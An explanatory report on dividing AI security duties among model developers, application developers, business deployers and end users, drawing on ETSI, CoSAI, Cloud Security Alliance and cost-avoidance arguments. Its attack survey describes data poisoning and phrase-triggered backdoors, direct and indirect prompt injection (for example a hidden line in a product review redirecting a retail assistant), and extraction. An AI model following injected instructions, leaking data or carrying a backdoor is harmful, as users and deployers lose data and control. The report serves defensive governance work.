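# Who is responsible for the security of AI systems: developers, businesses and end users

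## The parties, the attacks and the duties at issue

AI security is the protection of AI systems, and of the data and services connected to them, against people who try to steal from them, corrupt their behaviour or disable them. Much of it is ordinary computer security, since an AI system is software and runs on servers that need passwords, backups and updates. AI systems also face specific attacks through the data a model learns from, the text and images it receives, and the tools it can operate. One organisation rarely owns all of these parts, so standards bodies, lawmakers, vendors and their customers disagree about who must protect which part and who should answer for a failure.

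### From model developer to end user

Many AI products start from a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text. A model developer collects the training data and trains the model. An application developer builds a product on that model, often one that someone else trained. A business deployer uses the product in its own work or services, and the end user is the employee or consumer who interacts with it.

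Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, commissioned by the UK government, describes a small retailer whose chatbot answers shopping questions, recommends products and tracks orders by sending queries to an outside company's model. The retailer in the guide develops the chatbot itself. If it instead bought the chatbot from a software firm, four parties would be involved. The model developer would have chosen the training data and could retrain the model, but could not see the retailer's order records. The software firm would write the system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), add filters and link the chatbot to other programs, but could not inspect the training data. The retailer would decide whether the chatbot may only look up orders or may also issue refunds, and which product pages and customer reviews it draws on.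 The shopper would see a chat window and control what they type into it.

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, use the example of a customer-service chatbot to argue that each party can usually see and control only the components it manages. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, observe that developers know their models' limits but not how customers will use them. Customers, who do know the use, may never hear of the limits. Publishing a model for anyone to inspect helps only in part because, as Neumann and Singh point out, the software around it can stay as opaque as before.

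Documents give these parties different names. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, uses "developer" for anyone who creates or adapts a model or system, and "system operator" for the business that deploys it. It also includes "data custodians", who control data access and integrity, as the retailer does for its order records. Google's *Risks*, a catalogue of threats to AI systems, has only "model creators" and "model consumers" (firms that build products on models), so it has no category for the shopper. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU AI Act separates providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers. "Deployer" means the retailer under the AI Act, but Reed and colleagues use it for the firm in the middle that adapts the model, and call the retailer a "user".

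| Party | ETSI | EU AI Act | Google | Reed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Model creator | Developer |
| Application developer | Developer | Provider of an AI system | Model consumer | Deployer |
| Business deployer | System operator | Deployer | Model consumer, if it builds the product itself | Professional user |
| End user | End-user | No separate role | No separate role | Non-professional user, or recipient |

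### What an attack can damage

Security specialists classify harm by which of three properties it damages. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can get it. Integrity means that data stay uncorrupted and the system does what its owner intends. Availability means that legitimate users can get the service when they need it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the same three headings but replaces "confidentiality" with "privacy" to cover both the secrets of a model's construction and the personal data in its training set. For generative AI, it adds a fourth heading, misuse, which means getting a system to produce things its owner has tried to block.

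Some definitions of AI security count only deliberate attacks. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) also includes accidents that undermine the same properties as attacks do. The choice of definition affects who has which duties, because an assistant that leaks a customer's address through bad design has failed that customer even if nobody attacked it.

### How attackers get in

*Data poisoning* corrupts the data a model learns from. Developers sometimes gather text through published lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can buy domains on such a list and replace the pages. An attacker might plant pages that pair the retailer's name with a fraudulent helpline number, which the assistant later gives to shoppers. The attack enters through the model developer's part of the system, or through the application developer's if that firm trains the model further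 on its own data. It mainly harms integrity, though enough bad data can make a model useless and so unavailable. Some poisoning installs a backdoor, which is hard to notice in tests because the model works normally until a chosen word or phrase appears.

*Adversarial inputs* change what the model receives without changing the model itself. In the standard example, a few stickers on a stop sign make a self-driving car's vision system read it as a speed-limit sign. A dishonest shopper could doctor a photograph so that an automated returns checker classes an intact jacket as torn. The weakness is in the model, but the input arrives through a channel that the application developer built and the business opened, so Google lists both model creators and model consumers as able to reduce the risk. These attacks also harm integrity. In a variant that harms availability, attackers craft inputs that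 use as much computing time as possible, until the service slows or stops for everyone else.

*Prompt injection* exploits the fact that language models receive instructions and data in one stream, so words that should count as data can act as commands. Developers have so far been unable to eliminate this weakness. In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a shopper tells a retailer's assistant that the refund policy no longer applies and that it should approve the claim. The attack enters through the chat window, which the application developer built and the retailer offers to the public. It compromises integrity if it produces a wrongful refund, and confidentiality if it makes the assistant reveal its system prompt. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a small, fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of prompts for some combinations of model and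 dataset.

*Indirect* prompt injection comes from a third party who does not use the chat. The attacker leaves instructions in something the assistant will read later, such as a product review with a hidden line that directs the assistant to send shoppers to a copy of the store's login page. The instructions enter through outside content that the application developer or the retailer has connected, and the victim is often an innocent user. All three properties are at risk. The demonstrations that Vassilev and colleagues collect include an email assistant that forwards private messages to the attacker, a planted text that sets the model a long, pointless task before it may answer, and a message that gets the assistant to email copies of that message to the user's contacts. These demonstrations by researchers establish that the attacks are possible, but not how often criminals use them. The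 damage is greater when the system is an AI agent, meaning one that takes actions through tools, because an injected instruction can then make it move money or run code rather than only spoil an answer.

*Extraction* attacks use ordinary queries to obtain what the system should keep confidential. Models can memorise and repeat parts of their training data, and they can also disclose records that a business has connected to them. Vassilev and colleagues report that certain models revealed details such as email addresses at rates above 8%, sometimes attached to the wrong person. Other attackers try to copy the model itself. A competitor could send thousands of questions to the retailer's assistant and use the answers to train an imitation cheaply. Both kinds of attack harm confidentiality and come through whichever interface accepts the queries. Google assigns the defence against such copying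 to model consumers, because they control access to the application. The application developer therefore has to limit queries to protect a model that may belong to a different firm, the model developer.

*Compromised components* are ready-made parts that arrive unsafe: models, code libraries, or plugins that link a model to other services. Attackers once slipped a malicious package into a test version of PyTorch, a code library that many developers use to build models. Any of the three firms behind the retailer's assistant can install such a part, and it can damage all three properties. Conventional software usually declares the components it depends on, so a buyer can check for faulty ones. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that vulnerable models spread instead through chains of fine-tuning, in which one party trains another's model further, and through finished applications.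 The researchers could trace these routes only by combining several unconnected sources of data. If the retailer asked its supplier for a list of software parts, the list might not reveal a vulnerable model.

### The usual three-part division

Guidance for non-specialists commonly gives each group its own duty: developers build securely, businesses manage risk, and users receive the information they need. MinnaLearn's *Mitigating security risks*, a unit of an online course, takes this approach. Service providers, meaning those who design, develop and deploy AI systems, should learn the known attacks and practise security by design, which means planning protection from the start. They should also carry out threat modelling (listing systematically who might attack, how, and with what effect), test the system and search it for known weaknesses. Business users should work out what the general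 risks in the provider's documents mean for their own customers, profit and reputation, and include the results in the company's existing risk management. End users should learn that a product contains AI, what data it uses and what would happen if it were compromised, so that they can decide whether to use it.

The three duties overlap. Most of what MinnaLearn lists under private individuals is work for the provider, who has to write the documentation. The business's assessment also "relies heavily" on that documentation, so both businesses and individuals have little to work with if the provider writes little. MinnaLearn assigns threat modelling and security testing to both providers and businesses, with no rule for where one party's testing stops. It also uses the single term "service provider" for the company that trained the retailer's model and the company that built the assistant,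 without distinguishing between them.

Two of the course's expectations are hard to meet. The first is that providers give users a quantified likelihood of compromise, calculated from security tests. Vassilev and colleagues caution that current evaluations may underestimate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck could find, so a reassuring figure may reflect the testers' limited resources more than the actual risk. The second is that users can opt out, but the course acknowledges that a job applicant facing an automated recruitment system may have no other way to apply.

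### Why ordinary software security does not settle the matter

A programmer who finds a flaw in conventional software can usually locate the faulty lines, correct them and send out a patch. A model's behaviour comes from training, so there is no particular line to correct. Vassilev and colleagues note that the learning algorithms in wide use also lack the mathematical proofs of security that modern cryptography often relies on, so defenders adopt measures that appear to work but may later fail against new attacks. Scanning a model's files will catch some familiar problems but can miss a backdoor that the model learned from poisoned data. Vassilev and colleagues advise treating the model as untrusted and designing the rest of the system to limit the harm a bad output can do. This gives some of the work to the application developer, even when someone else introduced the weakness.

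The product also changes after purchase. A retailer that tested its assistant in spring may be running a different model by summer without installing anything, because the model developer retrained it. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and repeat their security tests. Reed and colleagues describe how an agent's behaviour can also drift during use as its interactions accumulate.

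Firms can also change roles or hold several at once. A company that trains a model and then uses it in its own offices is both developer and business deployer. Under the EU AI Act, a customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains, so an employer that reworks a bought-in program for ranking job applicants could take on its maker's duties. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) traced relationships among about 9,700 organisations in more than 13,000 public documents. They found that firms frequently occupy several roles at once, and they describe the supply chain as a network with loops. Their search began from 36 large model developers and did not include private contracts, so it probably understates the ties among smaller firms.

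Harm can arise even when every part works as its maker intended. Neumann and Singh imagine an employee telling a workplace support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. One component retrieves messages about late nights, another company's classifier flags a crisis, and the passing complaint becomes a formal report. No supplier has an obvious defect to fix. Investigators face the same difficulty in tracing the outcome of a security breach to one firm.

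### Four views of who should carry the burden

Some writers would assign each duty to whoever controls the relevant part of the system; *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that whoever controls a layer be liable when it fails. Others would place most of the burden on developers, who have more expertise and can fix a problem once for everybody. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that curbing the reproduction of sensitive training data works more reliably inside the model than through overlapping safeguards in every product. Still others would hold the business that deploys the system responsible. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that consulted 272 experts, one anonymous participant argued that deployers bear primary responsibility for protecting privacy because they choose the vendor, set the terms and deal with the users, though this was not a finding of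 the study. A fourth view relies on end users to protect themselves once they are properly informed, although *Regulating AI Agents* warns that software companies have at times pushed risk onto users who lacked the practical means to manage it. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether developers can remove the weaknesses at source, whether security information reaches those further down the supply chain, whether businesses test what they deploy, and who pays after a breach.

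## The case for dividing security by who controls what

Supporters of dividing security by control argue that a party can protect only what it can see and change, so each task should go to the party able to carry it out. They also expect each party to warn the others about risks it cannot remove. They took the idea from cloud computing.

### The cloud precedent

A cloud company rents out computing power from its own data centres. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, Amazon's cloud business secures the buildings, the machines and the virtualisation layer, the software that lets many customers share one machine. The customer patches the operating system it runs there, maintains its own programs and configures the firewall that AWS supplies. Amazon is therefore responsible if a burglar steals a disk from the data centre, while the customer is responsible if it skips a patch for six months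 and an attacker gets in. AWS's *Shared responsibility*, a guide for customers, calls these responsibilities security "of" the cloud and security "in" the cloud. How much the customer must secure depends on the service it chooses.

Microsoft extends the scheme to AI by splitting an AI application into three layers of tasks. Whoever performs the tasks in a layer is generally responsible for its security, although an AI provider may leave some settings to the customer. A business that runs its own model must protect the machines and the training data, while a business that subscribes to a finished assistant leaves that work to the seller. However, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that publishes security guidance, holds that a cloud customer stays accountable for a risk even after delegating its management.

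Companies that build AI agents argue that agents strengthen the case. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) breaks an agent into a model, a harness (the instructions and guardrails around the model), the tools it can use and the environment it runs in. An attacker can exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness or a tool with too many permissions. Anthropic trains its models to recognise prompt injection, monitors traffic for attacks and has outside testers attack its systems. It concedes that even together these measures don't guarantee security, and asks customers to choose carefully which tools, data and permissions they give an agent.

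The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, also calls agent security a shared responsibility. One of its examples is an email agent that can open a private inbox, read messages from strangers and send mail. An attacker who injects an instruction needs the agent to have all three abilities to steal private mail, so the theft fails if the agent reads only trusted senders or can write only to approved addresses. The model developer can make the model less likely to follow injected instructions, but whoever sets up the agent decides whether it has all three abilities. The Forum concludes that security guidance for each actor should cover the layers that actor directly controls.

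### A UK code that became a European standard

Governments and standards bodies have turned this principle into lists of duties. The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025, after a consultation in which 80% of respondents endorsed the plan and between 83% and 90% supported each principle. Respondents chose to take part, so the figures measure approval among interested parties, not among businesses at large. The government always intended the code to become the basis for an international standard. ETSI published a version as a technical specification in April 2025 and as a full European standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

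The code and the standard share thirteen principles, which follow an AI system through five phases:

- *Design* has four principles: train staff about AI threats, build the system to withstand attack, assess threats and manage risks, and keep people able to oversee the system.
- *Development* has five: track and protect assets, secure the infrastructure, check the supply chain, document data, models and prompts, and test.
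- *Deployment* has one, on informing and supporting the people who use the system.
- *Maintenance* has two: supply security updates and monitor behaviour.
- *End of life* has one: dispose of data and models securely.

The standard also recognises five groups of stakeholders: developers, system operators (businesses that deploy the system), data custodians, end users and "affected entities", meaning people and technologies that need not interact with the system. ETSI names the groups primarily responsible for twelve of the principles. It names developers for all twelve, system operators for eleven and data custodians for three. It names end users for none, because it created their category to identify the people whom the others should inform and protect.

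A firm's group depends on what it does. In the UK government's examples, a company that builds an AI system for its own staff is a developer, and a company that only uses other firms' components is a system operator. A vendor that sells models without developing or deploying them probably falls outside the AI code, although the government expects the government's general software code to apply. A reseller between a software firm and a retailer might therefore have no AI-specific duties, even if it is the only supplier the retailer speaks to.

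Several provisions base each party's duties on what it controls. Provision 5.2.1-4.1 requires developers, data custodians and system operators to check and clean data and inputs according to the access each has to them. A developer that lets outsiders send queries to its model must limit attacks through that channel, for example by capping the number of queries (5.2.2-2). When an AI system connects to other systems, developers and system operators must grant only the permissions it needs to function (5.1.2-6), a rule known as least privilege.

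### What each party must document, assess and test

Both documents use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. The UK government defines "shall" as a requirement "for the voluntary Code", so a company that never claims to follow the code breaks no rule by ignoring it. The table lists the main duties in the European standard, with their provision numbers.

| Task | Developer | Business deployer | End user |
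|---|---|---|---|
| Document (shall) | Keep an audit trail of models, datasets and prompts (5.1.2-3) and of system design and maintenance plans (5.2.4-1); record the source and use of public training data (5.2.4-2); keep an inventory of assets (5.2.1-1) | Keep an inventory of assets (5.2.1-1); justify in writing the use of any poorly documented or poorly secured component (5.2.3-2); log system and user actions (5.4.2-1) | None |
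| Document (should) | Give deployers the design documentation (5.2.4-1), including limits and likely failures (5.2.4-1.1); log changes to system prompts (5.2.4-3) | Write into contracts how it will help end users after an incident (5.3.1-3) | None |
| Assess (shall) | Analyse threats and manage risks (5.1.3-1), including risks from functions the system does not need (5.1.3-1.2); assess external components (5.1.2-4) and providers (5.1.2-7) | Analyse threats and manage risks (5.1.3-1); apply controls in view of cost and its tolerance for risk (5.1.3-1.3); assess external components (5.1.2-4) and providers (5.1.2-7) | None |
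| Assess (should) | Review threat models regularly and include AI-specific attacks (5.1.3-1) | Review threat models regularly and include AI-specific attacks (5.1.3-1); obtain assurance that outside parties can handle their share of the risk (5.1.3-3); analyse logs for unusual behaviour (5.4.2-2) | None |
| Test (shall) | Security-test everything it releases (5.2.5-1); re-run evaluations on released models it intends to use (5.2.3-3) | Test before deployment, with the developer's support (5.2.5-2); re-run evaluations on released models it intends to use (5.2.3-3) | None |
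| Test (should) | Use independent testers (5.2.5-2.1); share findings with deployers (5.2.5-3); test again after major updates (5.4.1-2) | Use independent testers (5.2.5-2.1) | None |
| Protect data (shall) | Guard sensitive data against unauthorised access (5.2.1-4) | Guard sensitive data against unauthorised access (5.2.1-4) | Guard sensitive data against unauthorised access (5.2.1-4) |

Provision 5.2.1-4 is the only one that explicitly gives end users a duty. Its examples of sensitive data are training and test data, which a shopper never holds. The provision fits an employee better, such as one who copies customer records into a chatbot to see what it can do. Elsewhere, end users either receive information and support or appear as possible attackers. Provision 5.2.5-4, for example, recommends that developers check whether a user could reconstruct secret parts of the model from its answers.

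Developers and deployers share most of the assessment duties, as they do in MinnaLearn's course, but under the standard the developer tests before release and the deployer then tests, with the developer's help, before putting the system to use. The deployer has wide discretion over what to do about the risks it finds, since provision 5.1.3-1.3 lets it consider cost and its own tolerance for risk. Two retailers could find the same weakness, protect their customers to very different degrees and both follow the standard. The customers, whose addresses are at stake, have no say in how much risk the retailer accepts.

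### How warnings travel down the chain

Dividing the work by control fails if the party at one layer does not know about weaknesses in another. To address this, ETSI provision 5.1.3-2 requires that system operators be told about any threat that developers identify but cannot resolve, so that the operators can include it in their own threat modelling. System operators must then pass the information to end users. The message should describe the risk and its possible effects in detail and recommend what to do.

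Prompt injection is a good example because developers cannot yet eliminate it. The firm that built the retailer's assistant would warn the retailer that hidden text in a web page can redirect the assistant. The retailer would work out what a redirected assistant could do with its order records, and might stop it from reading unmoderated reviews. The retailer would also tell shoppers about the risk and might advise them never to enter a password in the chat, though they may not be able to act on such a warning.

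Developers *shall* notify deployers of security updates (5.4.1-1), and an outside developer *shall* supply what a deployer needs to explain the system's limits and likely failures to end users (5.3.1-2 and 5.3.1-2.1). Developers *should* also share the findings of their security tests (5.2.5-3) and their design documentation (5.2.4-1), but they are not required to. A developer could therefore satisfy every requirement on testing and record-keeping without sharing the results. The retailer would know that prompt injection is possible, but not how often attacks succeeded in the developer's tests, which it would need to know to decide whether the assistant may handle refunds.

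The reporting provisions also do not settle what the company that trained the model must tell the firm that built the assistant. ETSI counts both as developers, and the provisions cover reporting from developers to system operators. The software firm must carry out due diligence on its supplier and assess outside components, so in practice it has to ask the model developer for the information it needs.

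### One accountable party for each activity

ETSI often assigns a duty to developers and system operators jointly. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) is stricter and says each activity should have exactly one accountable party. The coalition, a project of technology companies and security specialists under the standards organisation OASIS, approved the framework on 26 May 2026. The coalition's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026) explains that repairs are delayed after an incident because the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud company blames its customer, and the application team blames the model's limitations.

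The framework divides an AI system into five layers and lists the evidence that the parties at each layer should be able to produce.

| Layer | What it covers | Accountable parties | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Business and Usage | Rules for use, staff training, industry regulation | Deploying organisation or end user | AI policy, risk register, training records |
| AI Information | Data the system may use; employees' unapproved use of AI tools | Deploying organisation or end user; model provider | Privacy assessments, records of where data came from |
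| AI Application | The product, its safety systems and its links to other software | Application developer; agentic provider | Design documents, safety tests |
| AI Platform | The machines and services that run the model | Cloud or platform provider; model provider | Outside audit reports, guardrail settings |
| AI Model Provider | Training data and the model itself | Model provider | Model cards, red-team reports |

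An "agentic provider" supplies the software that lets a model plan, use tools and coordinate with other agents. A model card is a short document on a model's origin, intended use and test results. Three of the layers have two accountable parties because the coalition assigns one to each activity, and each layer contains several activities. In the application layer, for example, the application developer is accountable for connecting the product to data sources. Other parties may do part of that work or support it, but only the application developer answers for the outcome.

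Accountability also shifts as agents become more independent. The coalition grades agents from L0 to L5 on a scale adapted from the one for self-driving cars. An L0 system only supplies information, and an L1 system carries out single steps that a person starts. At both levels, the end user or the organisation keeps primary accountability. An L2 agent carries out a plan once a person has approved it, and an L3 agent acts within set limits while a person watches. Accountability for the agent's behaviour shifts at these levels to the application developer, who has to build the approval step or enforce the limits. An L4 agent works alone in one area while a person handles the exceptions, and an L5 agent makes decisions across areas that people review afterwards. For L4 and L5 agents, the agentic provider and the application developer share accountability, but the organisation is still accountable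 for the boundaries it sets and for its ability to step in.

Suppose the retailer's assistant drafts refunds and a clerk approves each one, which makes it an L2 system. The coalition holds the application developer accountable for the agent's behaviour, rather than the clerk or the retailer, even though a person agreed to each refund. Evidence on human approval gives some support for that choice. Anthropic reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated permission requests, and the Frontier Model Forum worries that people who click through them create only an illusion of oversight. A clerk who sees two hundred requests a day, each with a single "approve" button, has less control than the firm that designed the screen.

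Testing requirements also rise with the agent's level. At L2 and L3, organisations should test every quarter that a person can override the agent. At L4 and L5, they should test the emergency stop monthly or after each deployment. For L5 agents, they should also red-team the limits on the agent's decisions at least once a quarter.

### A chatbot tricked into leaking personal data

The coalition demonstrates its method on a chatbot that serves a company's customers and has access to a database. An attacker uses prompt injection to get past the chatbot's guardrails, and the chatbot reveals personal information from the database. Four parties are accountable, each for different controls:

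- The *model provider* answers for how easily prompt injection can sway the model, and for listing its known flaws in the model card.
- The *cloud or platform provider* answers for protections in the infrastructure, such as keeping customers' processes separate, which limit how far the damage spreads.
- The *application developer* answers for guardrails, checks on inputs and limits on data access, which should have kept the chatbot away from personal information in the first place.
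- The *deploying organisation* answers for classifying the data by sensitivity, deciding what the chatbot could reach and having a plan for incidents.

Investigators can then check each set of controls in turn. If the model card included a warning about prompt injection and the retailer had marked home addresses as off limits, but the software firm connected the whole customer table anyway, the software firm is mainly at fault and has to make the repair. If the retailer had never classified the data, the software firm had no instruction to follow, and the retailer also has repairs to make. The method is better for assigning repairs than for dividing blame, because all four sets of controls may have been weak and the framework has no rule for splitting the cost among them.

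An appendix also assigns accountability for each kind of text that reaches the model. The business customer is always accountable for what users type. Accountability for documents that the system retrieves depends on what the business bought. The application developer is accountable if the chatbot is a finished online product, the parties share accountability if the business built it on a managed platform, and the business alone is accountable if it runs everything on rented machines.

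For the retailer, these assignments do not always match control. If the retailer uses a finished product and an attacker hides an instruction in a product review, the software firm is accountable for the retrieved text. Yet the retailer publishes the reviews and could delete the instruction, while the software firm may never see it. If the attacker types the instruction into the chat window, the retailer is accountable for input from a stranger it cannot supervise. The first assignment depends on what the retailer bought, and the second is the same for every customer, so neither depends on who could have prevented the attack.

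### Five roles and an Agent Owner

The Cloud Security Alliance divides responsibility more finely. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes the alliance's catalogue of 247 control objectives in 18 domains, with separate guidelines for five roles: cloud service provider, model provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider and AI customer. One domain has 13 controls specific to models, covering poisoning, prompt injection and the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*, a commentary on the previous version, notes that some controls have a single owner while others are labelled "shared".

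Such a catalogue includes security objectives that laws do not cover. By Bregkou's count, the EU AI Act fully covers only 50 of the 247 objectives, partly covers 112 and does not cover 85, mainly because it does not prescribe security for data centres, encryption or employees' devices. The comparison measures the Act against the Alliance's own list, so it shows how far the two overlap, not whether the Act is adequate.

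Much of a business customer's auditing work is checking other people's work. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) advises AI providers to hire qualified independent assessors at least once a year, and to include adversarial tests where these apply. The customer obtains the resulting report, looks for gaps that matter to its own use and raises concerns. If the audit found a critical flaw, the customer tracks the repair and checks that it is adequate. Customers also write policies for their own use of AI and watch for unexpected behaviour. ETSI's provision 5.2.5-2 goes further on testing and requires deployers to run tests themselves. A small retailer could read an audit report more easily than it could simulate an attack, but the report would cover the supplier's product in general, not the retailer's order records.

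The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)*, released in June 2026, extends the five roles to systems that act on their own, keep memories, hand tasks to other agents and use tools belonging to other organisations. It adds a further role, the Agent Owner, which is ultimately accountable for everything the agent does and cannot delegate that accountability. This carries over the older cloud rule that a customer can delegate the management of a risk but not accountability for it. The model also defines a chain of accountability for tasks that one agent passes to another.

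The two schemes differ about highly autonomous agents. Under the coalition's framework, accountability for an agent's behaviour shifts towards the firms that built it, because they set its limits. Under the Alliance's model, one owner remains accountable however independent the agent becomes. If the retailer owned an agent that paid thousands of fraudulent refund claims without supervision, the coalition would first hold the application developer and the agentic provider accountable, while the Alliance would hold the retailer accountable. A customer with a complaint could identify a single owner more easily. The coalition's approach puts more pressure on the firms that can change the software, which matters if the retailer cannot change it.

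### Where the division blurs

The coalition's framework is not always consistent with its own rule. Its main matrix has 20 cells for the customer's duties, one for each combination of the five layers and four ways of buying AI, from a finished online product to bare rented machines. Eleven of them are marked "Shared". In seven more, the customer is fully accountable and, according to the key, the provider offers no default controls. Yet the provider's cell beside each of those seven is marked "Provider-managed", which the key defines as the provider owning and operating the layer. A retailer that rents bare machines, for example, would be fully accountable for the model even though the provider is listed as owning and operating it.

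Defenders can answer that "shared" here means each party has defined duties that complement the other's. The appendices largely support this. For a finished online product, the customer classifies its data and sets privacy policy, while the provider encrypts the data and filters content. Each of the 17 activities in the four detailed matrices has a single accountable party. The overlap in the main matrix therefore comes partly from summarising many tasks in one cell, although accountability for the behaviour of L4 and L5 agents remains shared even in the detailed text. The detailed matrices also combine "End User/Organization" in one column, so they don't separate a retailer's duties from those of its shoppers.

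Analysts at SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, raise a deeper objection to the cloud precedent. Cloud computing divided responsibility by layers of infrastructure, whereas agents spread authority along a chain of models, platforms, clouds, partners and customers. The analysts want shared accountability for the decisions and outcomes that the whole chain produces. Neumann and Singh's workplace chatbot is the kind of case they have in mind. Every component worked as intended and the employee still suffered harm, so a check of each layer would find nothing to repair. Naming an Agent Owner is one response, since the owner is accountable for the outcome whichever layer produced it. But this does not give the owner the power to change a supplier's component, so it gives up part of the original principle that duty should follow control.

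Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #1* records a discussion in Singapore among experts from industry, government and academia. Some compared developers to suppliers of raw materials, who are responsible for general quality but not for each use. Others compared them to makers of components, who have greater liability when their design choices shape the finished product and only they know its flaws. Under the second comparison, liability depends on knowledge as well as control, so a developer might reduce its liability by publishing detailed information about its model. Participants also noted that deployers increasingly train models further on their own data, which would shift some responsibility to them.

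Another concern is that the companies writing the rules often have a stake in them. Every company named beside a contributor or reviewer of the coalition's framework is a technology firm, including Meta, Cisco, Intel, Dell and Anthropic, and the co-chairs of its technical committee come from Anthropic and IBM. AWS and Microsoft publish the terms that divide duties between themselves and their own customers. Norhashim records that developers want to avoid significant liability for what deployers do, and that deployers want to avoid liability for what they cannot control, so neither side is a neutral judge of where the boundary belongs. Even so, the coalition's framework makes model providers accountable for their models' susceptibility to prompt injection, a weakness they cannot yet remove, and asks them for red-team results and training-data documentation. The UK code, by contrast, came from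 a government department that consulted publicly before publishing it.

These schemes are voluntary, and a vendor risks little by accepting accountability if failure has no consequences. The coalition says its framework defines none and leaves them to laws, contracts and company policy. Its supporters can point to ways of giving a voluntary scheme some force. ETSI has a companion specification for assessing whether a system meets its standard. The Cloud Security Alliance has a 320-item questionnaire, a registry where companies submit their self-assessments, and a higher level of certification that requires an outside audit. Buyers can ask vendors for either kind of assessment before signing a contract.

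Contracts can make the duties binding between two firms. ETSI requires developers and deployers to carry out due diligence on any external provider, and recommends that they ensure the provider follows the standard. The coalition advises customers to rewrite vendor contracts around its matrices and to demand accountability clauses from suppliers of L5 agents. How far this works depends on bargaining power. Norhashim reports that banks negotiate specific terms with AI developers because regulators hold banks directly liable for failures in the systems they use. Other customers face a "take it or leave it" contract when only a few developers offer a suitable model and their terms hardly differ. A small retailer in that position takes on whatever duties the supplier assigns to it, including some for parts of the system that it cannot see or change.

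## The case for placing most of the burden on developers

Supporters of security by design want developers to do most of the security work that a non-negotiable contract can leave to a small retailer. They argue that the retailer would do this work badly and that thousands of other customers would have to repeat it. They apply this argument to both model developers and application developers, but for different parts of the product.

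### The policy of national cyber agencies

Governments first took this position on ordinary software. In its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, the US government proposed to shift the burden of security from individuals, small businesses and local governments to the organisations best placed to reduce risk for everyone. A month later, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* with partner agencies from six other countries, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The agencies asked software makers to take responsibility for their customers' security. They also wanted products to be secure by default, meaning that they resist common attacks as soon as the customer switches them on, at no extra charge. Software makers often publish "hardening guides" that list the settings a customer should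 tighten after installation. The agencies wanted them instead to ship products with tight settings and publish "loosening guides" that explain the risk of relaxing each one.

The NCSC and CISA applied the policy to AI in *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (November 2023), again with partners abroad. They reasoned that end users, and firms that build on another company's AI component, usually lack the visibility or expertise to assess its risks. They therefore said that suppliers of AI components should take responsibility for security further down the supply chain, and that a supplier that cannot remove a risk should tell its customers about the risk and how to use the component safely. The guidelines are advice, and there is no penalty for ignoring them.

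The agencies' policy differs from dividing responsibility by control when a customer could have prevented the harm but the product made that unlikely. Suppose the software firm delivers the assistant with access to every customer record, and the retailer never finds the setting that restricts it. Dividing responsibility by control would put the fault on the retailer, which could have changed the setting, whereas under the agencies' policy the software firm should have restricted access by default.

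### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The economic argument comes from accident law. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to place the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest expense.

In a hypothetical AI example, a developer could close a weakness in its agent for $5 million. If it does not, each of its 10,000 business customers has to spend $2,000 on a filter, for a total of $20 million. The developer's fix saves $15 million, and it is cheaper as long as the product has more than 2,500 customers.

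That comparison assumes both measures work equally well. Suppose instead that an unprotected customer faces a 1% chance each year of a $400,000 breach. Its expected annual loss is $4,000, or $40 million across all customers. The table uses these invented figures to compare the totals for one year, in millions of dollars.

| Who acts | Spending | Expected losses that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
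| Nobody | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Every customer, preventing 90% of losses | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| The developer, preventing 75% of losses | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| The developer, preventing 40% of losses | 5 | 24 | 29 |
| Both, with filters preventing 90% of what a 75% fix lets through | 25 | 1 | 26 |

The developer's fix has to prevent at least 52.5% of losses to beat the customers' filters. The argument therefore depends both on how few developers there are and on how well they can fix a weakness.

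Some customers should still add their own protection. After a 75% fix, the average customer has an expected loss of $1,000, so a $2,000 filter that prevents $900 of it isn't worth buying. But a bank with ten times the exposure would prevent $9,000 in losses for the same price.

Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972) by asking which party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. A developer that monitors its product sees attacks on many customers and can estimate how often they succeed, while a retailer that suffers one breach in ten years has almost no data for an estimate.

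Software markets often fail to fund such a valuable fix, even though customers could in principle cover the $5 million by paying $500 each. The computer scientist Ross Anderson explained this failure in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). Buyers cannot tell a secure product from an insecure one, so they will not pay extra for security, and a maker that delays its product to improve it loses customers to faster rivals.

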